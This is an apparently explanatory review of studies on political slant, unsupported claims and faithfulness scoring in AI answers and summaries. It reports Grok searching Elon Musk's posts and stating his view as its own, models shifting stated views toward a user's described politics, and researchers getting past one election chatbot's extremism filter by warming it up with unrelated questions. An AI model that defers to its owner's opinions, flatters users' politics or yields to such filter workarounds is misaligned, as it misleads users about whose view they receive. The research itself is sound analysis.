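Every method lowered both the BiasRatio and Coverage, and DPO had by far the largest effect on both. It cut the density of biased facts by two thirds in Llama and three quarters in Qwen, but it also reduced Coverage by about half in Llama and more than 60% in Qwen. Lai and colleagues conclude that bias fell mainly because the models' answers contained less information.

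This is unsurprising because the training setup penalised answers for repeating biased facts but didn't reward them for keeping unbiased ones, which made a short, vague answer a safe choice. A prompt that asks for neutrality may have a similar but milder effect, because leaving out a disputed point is easier than describing it fairly.

Shortening alone wouldn't lower the BiasRatio, though. If someone deleted half the facts in the congestion-charge answer at random, about 30% of the remaining facts would still be biased on average. The ratio falls only if shortening removes a larger share of the biased facts than of the others. It plausibly does, because a very brief answer tends to keep the main event, which all three articles report, and drop details that only one of them mentions.

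But in that case SBias should have fallen too, and it rose after DPO for all three sides in both models. These figures are very hard to reconcile. A question has about 2.7 biased reference facts, so at an average SBias of 0.66, Qwen's answers after DPO would repeat about 1.8 of them. An answer would need about 75 facts for those 1.8 to make up only 2.4% of it, but Qwen's ordinary answers have 22, so this doesn't fit the explanation that the model said less. The same estimate gives 16 facts for the ordinary answers, which is low but roughly right.

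The stated averaging rule doesn't explain the mismatch. Lai and colleagues leave a question out of one side's average if that side has no biased facts to repeat. Those facts come from the reference answers, which are the same for every system, so the same questions should drop out for every system. Perhaps the calculation also left out some answers that repeated no biased facts, which would inflate SBias most for the systems that repeat the fewest, but that is only a guess. Until someone explains the mismatch, the DPO results are poor evidence that preference training makes models repeat more of the slant.

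The loss of information is easier to believe because Huang and colleagues found something similar with different data. They tried several prompts meant to make news summaries fairer and counted how many of the people, places and organisations in the sources still appeared in the summaries. The count fell in all three model families.

Slant in summaries may be avoidable. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, mapped the events in a set of articles, including how the events relate, which articles describe the same one, and what moral opinions the articles express about them. They then used the map to guide a neutral summary. Automatic scores and human ratings both showed less slant in the wording and the choice of facts, and the summaries also preserved more of the content. Unlike an instruction to be neutral, a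 map like this gives the model a record of what each article contributes.

### Statements the sources don't support

An answer can also pick up a slant from what the model adds. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, looked for a political pattern in these additions. They took 21,727 American news articles labelled left, centre or right, and had Llama 3 8B write one neutral question about each. Four models then answered using only the article, and a detection model marked each sentence in their answers that the article contradicted or didn't support.

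Finally, a classifier labelled each unsupported sentence as left-leaning or right-leaning. The researchers left out the centre articles at this stage because a three-way classifier was less reliable.

| Model | Unsupported sentences | Labelled left-leaning | Labelled left-leaning when the source leaned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
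| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |

Across all four models, 67.5% of the unsupported sentences were labeled left-leaning. For right-leaning articles, the share was 63.2%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models rely on left-leaning assumptions from training when they stop following the source.

Some evidence suggests that the models were guessing. In the three open models, the entropy, or uncertainty, of each word choice averaged 0.64 in unsupported sentences and 0.32 in supported ones. According to the study's statistical model, a difference of that size roughly triples the odds that a sentence is unsupported. Higher entropy also went with more left-leaning labels in DeepSeek and Llama, but not in Mistral.

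Some of the unsupported sentences may have been true. The articles came from AllSides, like those in PoliFrameQA, and the one sample Wang and colleagues print breaks off mid-sentence. If the other texts were also excerpts, a model could have added a correct fact that appeared later in the full article. That fact would still be an addition to the source the model was given, but it wouldn't be the "misinformation" the paper warns about.

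### Whether the classifier itself leans left

The conclusion about political drift rests on a weak classifier. It scored 0.74 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Its developers trained and tested it on up to 256 tokens of each article, headline first, but then used it on single sentences, which contain far less information. It also had no neutral option, so it gave a political label even to a bland sentence about the date of a hearing.

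Wang and colleagues reply that the classifier labelled only 53.4% of the test articles as left-leaning, when half were, so its bias toward that label is too small to explain the 67.5% figure. They also argue that random mistakes would hide a pattern instead of creating one. Both arguments depend on the classifier making the same kinds of mistakes on sentences as on articles.

The estimated drift depends heavily on how accurately the classifier labels sentences. On articles, it gave the left-leaning label to 77% of the left-leaning texts and 30% of the right-leaning ones. If those rates held for sentences, an observed left-leaning share of 67.5% would imply a true share of about 80%, and the study would have understated the drift. But if, with so little text, the classifier labelled 70% of left-leaning sentences and 65% of right-leaning ones as left, an even mix would also produce an observed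 share of 67.5%.

Based on the published figures, about 70% of the unsupported sentences generated from left-leaning articles were labelled left-leaning, only 7 points more than for right-leaning articles. When the classifier labelled whole articles, the gap was 47 points. The smaller gap may mean that the unsupported sentences come from the model's training and have little to do with the article, or that the classifier can't tell left from right in a single sentence and usually labels it "left".

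Running the classifier on the supported sentences in the same answers would help to settle this, because they are just as short and their content comes from the articles. If 67% of them were also labelled left-leaning, the unsupported sentences would show no sign of extra drift. If the classifier correctly separated supported sentences drawn from left and right sources, the finding of leftward drift would be much more convincing. Wang and colleagues labelled only the unsupported sentences, so the drift remains unproven.

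The political lean found can also depend on the classifier. Huang and colleagues gave 13 models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and scored the summaries with a different classifier. Ten of the models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content. For Gemma-3-27B, 66% was right-leaning and 25% left-leaning. These scores cover whole summaries rather than only unsupported sentences, so both studies could be right. But neither classifier alone is enough to conclude that language models push the news to the left or right.

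The four models that Wang and colleagues tested are also small or old. GPT-4o-mini added far fewer unsupported sentences than the others, but about the same share of its unsupported sentences received the left-leaning label. If the pattern is real, better models may add fewer unsupported sentences, but the ones they add may lean left just as often.

### What newer products add and soften

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries in February and March 2026 from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Each summary covered one article, so the browsers didn't have to choose between sources. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% couldn't be verified from the article.

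Outright invention was rare. In a closer reading of 880 sentences, an annotator found 163 that were contradicted or unverifiable, and only nine of these were made up. Still, one in ten summaries contained a made-up sentence. Almost a third of the errors were mistakes of attribution, which often happened when a summary merged two people's statements. If one person says X and another says Y, the summary may report that both people said X and Y. This matters more in stories about opinions, where it gives people views they never expressed.

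When Xia and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate political slant, neutral articles almost always got neutral summaries. The exceptions tended to lean the same way as the outlet, so these summaries also don't show a simple leftward drift. Among summaries of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% leaned right and 1% leaned left. For left-leaning outlets, 6% leaned left and almost none leaned right. GPT-5.2's ratings matched a person's on only 80% of a small sample, so differences of a few points call for some caution.

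More often, the summaries softened a view the article did express. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a more neutral summary. This makes the summary a less faithful account of what the writer thinks, though many readers would welcome it. Comet described one article as arguing that it was misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge's summary began by saying the article discussed whether Trump was responsible, which turns an argument into an open question.

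The softening was also uneven. The browsers toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them, compared with 35% and 33% for Democrats. Xia and colleagues think part of the difference comes from the articles, because praise is often in the framing and easy to drop, while criticism tends to be the substance of the story. But Edge itself may also treat the parties differently. It usually calls its summaries "concise" but sometimes calls them "neutral" instead, which it did for 6.6% of the articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats.

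## Stating the model's own view, a party's or a person's

A checker can't judge whether a stated view is wrong without knowing whose view the answer was meant to give, and this is often unclear with retrieval-grounded systems.

Suppose three residents ask a system about the congestion charge. The first asks whether the city should keep it, and the system gives its own view. The second asks whether the Liberal group on the council supports it. The third uploads a long interview with a neighbour and asks whether the neighbour would vote to double the charge. The system could answer "yes" to all three, but each answer would need to be checked in a different way.

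The correct answer to the question about the Liberals is the group's position. The group may have stated it in a manifesto, a council vote or a reply to a questionnaire, and these don't always agree, so someone has to decide which record counts. If the corpus contains only the manifesto and the manifesto doesn't mention the charge, the right answer is that the documents don't give the group's position.

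The question of what the neighbour thinks also has a correct answer, but only she can give it, so the system has to predict it from what she said about other things. Even the best possible predictor would sometimes be wrong, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again.

A checker can't use outside facts to settle whether the system's own view is correct, but can test whether the view stays the same when only the wording or the person asking changes, and whether the system presents someone else's opinion as its own.

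### Reporting a party's position

Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, voters could put questions to two chatbots about the parties' programmes. One, *Wahl.chat*, began as a student project in November 2024, according to the Technical University of Munich's page about it. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer from manifestos and added web results from the search service Perplexity. The other, WAHLWEISE, used Meta's Llama.

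Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, compared both chatbots with the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular questionnaire from the Federal Agency for Civic Education. It records whether each party officially agrees, disagrees or is neutral on 38 statements. The researchers asked about five parties and worded each question in two ways. One version offered all three options, and the other asked only whether the party agreed.

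Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's own in 25% of cases and was the exact opposite in 5.53%. With five parties, 38 statements and two wordings, there were 380 answers, of which about 95 differed and 21 were reversals. In the other 74 or so mismatches, either Wahl.Chat or the party, but not both, was neutral, which is usually a much smaller error than a reversal. WAHLWEISE differed in 54% of cases, but that figure includes refusals and replies that the context was missing, both of which the researchers counted as neutral.

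The model's own political lean is unlikely to be the main cause of the chatbots' mismatches. Dormuth and colleagues also asked plain language models for their own views on the 38 statements. By the Wahl-O-Mat's scoring formula, GPT-4o's answers agreed 81% with the Left Party and 27% with the right-wing AfD. If Wahl.Chat had been replacing the parties' views with views like these, it should have done worst on the AfD. But it did best on the AfD, with 21% mismatches, and worst on the Greens, with 32%. Some manifestos may be clearer than others, though, which could also affect these rates.

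### How a reversal happens

The FDP, a pro-market liberal party, agreed in the Wahl-O-Mat that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat gave the opposite answer with both wordings.

Its answer began with the FDP's support for innovative, climate-friendly heating. It then mentioned the party's emphasis on "openness to technology" and on market instruments such as trading in carbon certificates. It inferred from these points that the FDP "could" oppose running new heaters exclusively on fossil fuels.

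The first two points may well be fair paraphrases of the manifesto. The mistake is in the inference, because a party can favour heat pumps and still oppose a ban on gas boilers. In German politics, "openness to technology" usually means that the state shouldn't prescribe or forbid a particular technology, so the chatbot's evidence pointed towards agreement. With the second wording, the answer opened with an unqualified "No" and then repeated the same paragraph, including the "could". A checker who checked each claim separately would probably find support for most of the answer.

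### A questionnaire is not a manifesto

The parties answered the Wahl-O-Mat's statements directly, but their manifestos may be vague on the same points or omit them. The 25% figure therefore doesn't show that Wahl.Chat misreported its corpus a quarter of the time.

For example, the researchers asked whether the Greens wanted to abolish the EU's higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's support for the EU's negotiations with China that it probably opposed abolition. Asked again two days later, Wahl.Chat described the manifesto similarly but concluded that it contained no explicit position. The second answer represents the source more carefully, but it counts as neutral when compared with the questionnaire, and therefore as a mismatch if the party took a side.

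TU Dortmund (2025), the researchers' university, announced that the chatbots' answers sometimes deviated strongly from the manifestos. Establishing how often they did would require checking every mismatch against the manifesto, which the study reports doing only for examples.

At least one of those examples does contradict the manifesto. The SPD, which led the government at the time, supported continued military aid to Ukraine in both the questionnaire and its manifesto. With the first wording, WAHLWEISE answered that the party had no clear position. With the second, it answered that the SPD did not agree, explaining that the manifesto mentioned humanitarian and financial help but took no clear position on military support. Either the retriever missed the relevant passage or the generator didn't use it, and with the second wording the system also treated the lack of evidence as opposition.

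In 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, WAHLWEISE switched to "disagrees" when the question no longer offered a neutral option. It had previously labelled 84 of these as neutral and 15 as agreement. No combination moved in the other direction.

A question can also presuppose a position that no party holds. WAHLWEISE blocked most direct questions about extremist groups, but the researchers got past the filter by first asking about education and digitisation. They then asked which party was most likely to represent the values of a banned far-right group. WAHLWEISE named the FDP and cited the "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude" of both the party and the group.

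Neither tool's developers appear to have replied publicly to the study, although WAHLWEISE's had already written in 2024 that such systems needed more research. When Dormuth and colleagues repeated some of the tests a few days later, they couldn't reproduce all the results, particularly for Wahl.Chat, so the exact percentages may have held only briefly.

### Separating retrieval from reading

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of where such errors arise. Chalkidis (2024, *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*) used a questionnaire for the 2024 European Parliament election, with 30 statements and the answers of 27 parties. Each answer was justified by an excerpt from the party's programme or a public statement that experts had selected. Two models released in December 2023 had to predict whether each party agreed or disagreed with each statement.

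| What the model received | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 76% | 82% |
| Web search results | about 84% | about 85% |
| Its own summary of the party and its likely view | 77% | 84% |
| The party's justification | 91% | 91% |

When given the right passage, the smaller model did as well as the larger one. The justification raised Mixtral's score by nine points, while web search raised it by only about three. Searching only the manifestos of the seven European-level parties added another 1.5 points for those parties, and Chalkidis found that the retrieved paragraphs weren't always very relevant. So the main weakness was finding the right passage, though the models still made mistakes when they had it.

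Both models were also right about most positions without any documents, so a correct answer about a party is poor evidence that a system used the manifesto. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across individual political groups, which the averages don't show.

The 91% isn't comparable with Wahl.Chat's 75% because Chalkidis reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, while most of Wahl.Chat's mismatches involved a neutral answer. Wahl.Chat's reversal rate of 5.53% is the closer comparison, and it looks good next to these older models' results.

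*Polistemics* (2026) avoids the mismatch between questionnaire and manifesto. It uses official questionnaires from the 2025 German and Dutch elections and gives the model the explanation that the party supplied with its answer. The document and the answer key therefore come from the same place. The researchers then change the evidence in five ways:

- They remove the explanation.
- They rewrite it to be vague.
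- They add a conflicting passage from another party.
- They bury it among four similar but irrelevant passages.
- They replace it with the position of the party's most distant opponent.

The last change, like the substituted answers in Longpre's experiments, tests whether a model follows the context or its knowledge from training.

Voters may also ask a model to recommend a candidate. Errors are harder to see in a recommendation, because a voter who receives only a name can't tell whether the model misreported a position or left a candidate out. For *OB-Wahl per KI*, Schwarz (2026) collected 324 answers about the September 2026 mayoral election in Oldenburg, Germany, from web-search models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. One question asked which of the nine candidates best suited someone who wanted safe cycle paths, good public transport and practical solutions for drivers. The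 models dropped some candidates before comparing the rest, interpreted the same priorities differently and sometimes confused candidates. This was a small test by a local project, and it used the developer interfaces instead of the chat apps.

### Predicting what a person thinks

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers then put each full transcript into a language model's context and told the model to answer as that person. There was no retrieval step, so the model always had the whole interview.

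The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The model picked the person's actual answer 68.85% of the time. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divide one figure by the other:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

This is the source of the widely quoted claim that the simulations are 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Dividing by people's own consistency is fair, but the resulting scale makes the simulations seem to capture more about each individual than they do. Random guessing would score 0.33. A model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14 to reach 0.85.

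In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and accuracy with the interviews barely changed, at 69.4%. They also found that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Even if the model got every question in these two groups right, at least 19 of its 69 correct answers per hundred questions had no basis in the interview.

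Adding survey answers to the interview made the simulations more individual. With both, they agreed with the real person on 73% of questions and with a simulation given no personal information on 64%. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the real person on 61% and with the no-information simulation on 75%, so they were closer to a generic American than to the person they were supposed to represent.

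The simulated people were still too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in simulations that used interviews and surveys. A simulated panel would therefore make the public look more neatly divided into liberals and conservatives than it is.

### Why accuracy can hide the individual

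A larger set of tests was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulations from people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their simulations. They measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers / range of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between real and simulated answers across people.

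| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the personal answers to the demographics barely changed accuracy but raised the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation based on demographics might predict 3 for both, while one based on the full data might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the simulation based on the full data puts the two people in the right order.

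A correlation of 0.2 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained, and the correlation was lower on political questions. Despite their 75% accuracy, simulations this weak would be little help in identifying which residents oppose the congestion charge.

It isn't obvious why Park's results look so much better, but the questions seem a likelier explanation than the interviews. Peng and colleagues used many new questions, while the General Social Survey covers familiar topics that a model may know from training. In the revised paper, survey answers alone worked about as well as interviews on the General Social Survey. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) likewise found that fuller personal data improved simulations, but the gain did not differ significantly between AI interviews and fixed questionnaires.

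The type of question matters in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026). Su, Liu and Hu interviewed 46 people for an hour each, then gave them 25 dilemmas in which values conflict. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers from the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the most common answer among the other participants predicted 40.7%. The sample is small, but the results rule out a gain from the interview of more than about three percentage points.

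Su and colleagues had another model examine the errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. In a separate check, the model read the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers and chose the option the evidence favoured. Where it found relevant evidence, its choice matched the person's answer less often than the majority answer did. The same interviews did help GPT-5 identify personality types.

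A prediction about a person can be wrong even if it cites a real quotation and follows sensibly from it. The neighbour may say in her interview that she cares about clean air, then vote against a higher charge because her son drives to work. A system therefore has much better evidence for reporting that she cares about clean air than for reporting how she would vote.

### When Grok looked up its owner's opinion

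In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requested a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning included a statement that it had no personal opinions. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for posts from his account, and answered "Israel".

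MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that, on another question about the conflict, the data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 54 citations out of Grok's 64 that referred to Musk's views.

The published system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, did not mention Musk. It told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok treated Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation.

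The retriever may have worked perfectly here. Grok searched for Musk's posts and found them, and they may well have supported the answer. The problem is that Grok stated the answer as its own view. It could instead have written "Musk has expressed support for Israel," a report about a named person that readers could check.

Grok responded very differently when the question was "who should one support" instead of "who do you support". It ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides, although the prompt asked for one word. Another user who asked the original question got the answer "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements. This is consistent with the search determining the answer, but a couple of runs can't establish that, because the same prompt can give different answers by chance.

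xAI first responded by changing the prompt. By July 13 it included a note that relying on the developers' public statements was not the desired policy and that a fix to the model itself was in progress, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). On July 15, xAI added that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second post by Willison (2025) quotes a related change, which told Grok to avoid searching when users asked about its own identity or preferences.

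Skipping the search removes the most obvious way for Musk's opinions to enter the answer, but it also makes the answer harder to check, because users have no list of sources to inspect. The view then has to come from training and the prompt, and the training data may also contain many of Musk's posts.

### Different words, different view

One-sided documents can shift a model's stated view, but so can the wording of a question alone. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording with POLI-SHIFT, a dataset covering ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions about the same policy, using words that opposite sides prefer, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They gave the questions to seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three closed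 ones.

The change of wording reversed which side the open models supported in 16.9% of pairs (24.0% for multiple-choice answers and 9.8% for free text). For the closed models, the rate was 4.2% (7.3% for multiple-choice answers and 1.2% for free text). GPT-6 Luna accounts for nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals. Its rate was 20.9%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were at 0.9% or below. The gap between open and closed models is therefore mostly due to differences between individual models.

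The free-text figure for the open models is uncertain because judge models scored those answers, and the reversal rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across the three judges. Some reversals may also be chance, since models occasionally contradict themselves when asked the same question again. But chance can't explain the overall pattern. In all ten models and both formats, the average answer moved towards the side whose words the question used, by 0.16 to 1.55 points on a five-point scale.

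"Illegal" and "undocumented" aren't synonyms, so a model that answers differently depending on the word isn't necessarily making a mistake. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this, and the same caution applies more strongly to their test of premises, where one question might mention pressure on public services and another the benefits of immigration for growth. Answers differed by 1.14 points on average, but part of that difference may come from the model discussing the premise it was given.

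These tests didn't involve retrieval. In a system that searches first, a question's wording could affect the answer twice, because retrievers also tend to return passages that share the query's stance. A resident who asks about the "congestion tax" and one who asks about the "clean air charge" might get different passages, and the generator might then lean further towards each resident's view.

The models also shifted their answers towards the user's politics when a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative. The gap between the answers given to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. Moving with the user's politics would be sensible if the task were to predict that user's opinions, but the researchers were asking for the model's own view.

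## Scoring whether statements are supported by their sources

Many of the percentages in the previous sections come from splitting an answer into atomic facts and comparing each one with the source. This method works fairly well for facts, although the result depends heavily on who or what does the comparing. It works much less well for opinions.

### Split, check and count

*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses one component to break the text into elementary statements, a second to label each statement, and a third to calculate the score from the labels.

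Suppose a system answers a question about the congestion charge like this: "The charge began in 2023 and cut traffic by a fifth. Buses run faster, the revenue pays for new crossings, and shops in the centre are selling more." The answer contains five atomic facts.

| Atomic fact | What the retrieved passages contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The charge began in 2023 | The same year | Supported |
| It cut traffic by a fifth | A fall of an eighth | Contradicted |
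| Buses run faster | Shorter journey times | Supported |
| The revenue pays for new crossings | A list of crossings paid for by the charge | Supported |
| Shops in the centre are selling more | Nothing about sales | Absent |

The best-known score of this kind comes from RAGAS, a set of automatic measures that Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced for systems without reference answers. One prompt tells a language model to create one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. A second prompt asks whether the context supports each statement and requires a short explanation before each yes or no. The score, which RAGAS calls faithfulness, is

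F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number with a "yes". Here F = 3/5 = 0.6.

RAGAS treats contradicted and absent statements alike, but DeepEval, another evaluation tool, only penalises statements that contradict the context, so the same answer would score 4/5 = 0.8. This definition can give high scores to unsupported answers. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, systems with retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on DeepEval's measure, while a model with no documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing for it to contradict. Similarly, if an answer attributes to residents a view that none of them expressed, the passages usually won't mention that view, so DeepEval won't penalise it.

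Both versions measure precision, the share of the answer's statements that pass. Measuring what an answer leaves out requires recall, the share of items on a reference list that the answer includes, and opinion questions rarely come with such a list.

### Who does the checking

Entailment classifiers are small models that estimate whether one text implies another. One of them, AlignScore, is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older language model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Some companies train small models to find unsupported content. Vectara, which sells retrieval and checking software, uses its own model, HHEM, to score whole summaries from 0 to 1 and counts those below 0.5 as hallucinated.

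General judge models need no special training, only a prompt like the ones in RAGAS. They can also learn from examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which Vectara's researchers built because they saw limitations in existing detectors. FaithJudge gives the judge a set of hallucinations that people have labelled, and the researchers report a substantial improvement.

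Researchers validate a checker by comparing its labels with people's. Raw agreement can look impressive by luck, so many also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), GPT-4o and a human annotator agreed on 88% of the facts they checked against a context, with a kappa of 0.76. Two humans agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.84, so GPT-4o was almost as good a judge as a second person on this material.

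*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) got a much worse result with VeriScore, a tool that checks claims against web search results. On a sample drawn from 958 claims about scientific concepts, VeriScore agreed with human annotators 69% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. These figures may overstate VeriScore's accuracy, because the annotators relied mainly on the same search snippets as the tool. The two studies differ in both tool and material, so it isn't clear which explains the gap, but a good validation result on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

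People aren't perfectly consistent either. Experts who labeled claims from long research reports for the *DeepFact* benchmark (2026) rechecked most of their labels about a month later and kept 92.7% of them. The second time, they could see AI systems' verdicts and reasoning, so some of the changes may have been corrections. Still, a checker that agrees with one expert 93% of the time on such claims may have little room to improve.

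RAGAS is often quoted as agreeing with humans 95% of the time, but the test was easy. Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT answer a question about each, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Annotators chose the answer that was more faithful to the page, and RAGAS agreed with them if it gave that answer the higher score. Guessing would have agreed 50% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10 agreed 72% of the time, so splitting the answer into statements, as RAGAS does, did help. But the test doesn't show that RAGAS can tell a 0.80 answer from a 0.85 one, or that 80% of the statements in an answer scoring 0.80 are supported.

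### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Suppose a checker flags 20% of statements as unsupported. In a validation test, it caught 80% of the statements that people considered unsupported and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. If t is the true unsupported share, then

0.20 = 0.80t + 0.10(1 − t)

which gives

t = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 0.14

So the true rate is about 14%. Out of 1,000 statements, about 143 are unsupported, and the checker flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 supported statements, so 86 of its 200 flags, or 43%, are false alarms. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

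This checker overstates the rate of unsupported statements when the true rate is below a third and understates it when the true rate is above a third. This makes differences between systems look smaller than they are, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 7.

The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the 10% rate had come from only 50 supported statements, five of them wrongly flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. At 4%, the corrected unsupported rate would be 21%. At 20% or more, it would be zero, because false alarms alone could explain every flag. A validation sample of 50 or 100 statements is usually too small for a precise correction, though it may be enough to show that a checker is useful.

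### Where the leaderboards stand

FACTS Grounding tests whether models can write long responses using only a document in the prompt. It has 1,719 examples, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version in December 2025, replacing the judge models but keeping the prompts. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The leaderboard still accepts new models, and these four now have successors, so the launch scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

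FACTS Grounding scores whole responses and fails any that contain an ungrounded claim, so a score of 74.2% doesn't mean that a quarter of the statements were unsupported. If each response contained 15 claims, and each claim independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, about 74% of responses would pass.

Older scores were higher. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version, the best model scored 83.6%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently from that version. The change of judges is a much better explanation for the model's lower score in December than a decline in the model itself.

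Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The published precision and recall figures imply that people rated 252 responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, and that the judges performed as follows.

| Judge | Version | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
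| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 10 | 3 | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | Old | 20 | 29 | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Old | 19 | 54 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current | 33 | 42 | 23.4% |
| GPT-5 | Current | 46 | 69 | 35.9% |

The leaderboard averages the judges' scores. On these 320 responses, the old judges would have given an average of 85.9% and the current ones 70.3%, while people accepted 78.8%. Changing the judges alone would therefore have lowered the score by 15.6 points. For comparison, the two scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 13.6 points.

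The current judges catch far more ungrounded responses, but they also wrongly flag far more grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash flags close to the true share of 21.3% only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. It misses more than half of the ungrounded responses, so its judgment of any single response is unreliable.

The earlier correction can't explain every score on the leaderboard. Together, the current judges caught 58% of the ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 22% of the grounded ones. At those rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% becomes about 90%. But OpenAI's o3 failed 63.8% of the time, and the expected failure rate would be only 58% even if all its responses were ungrounded. One reason for the excess is that the benchmark also fails responses that are too vague to address the request. The judges' error rates probably also vary between models, so a correction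 needs a validation sample from the system being tested.

Vectara's current leaderboard measures something similar with more than 7,700 articles, also up to 32,000 tokens long. Each model summarises the articles, and HHEM scores the summaries. At launch, soon after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara attributes the higher rates on the new leaderboard to longer and harder articles.

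Oddly, a small, cheap model beat the leading ones. More capable models may draw more inferences from an article, which the prompt forbids, but HHEM may also be more likely to flag a supported summary when it is complex. Vectara's launch article doesn't report how often HHEM agrees with human judges on the new articles, so the ranking alone can't show which explanation is right.

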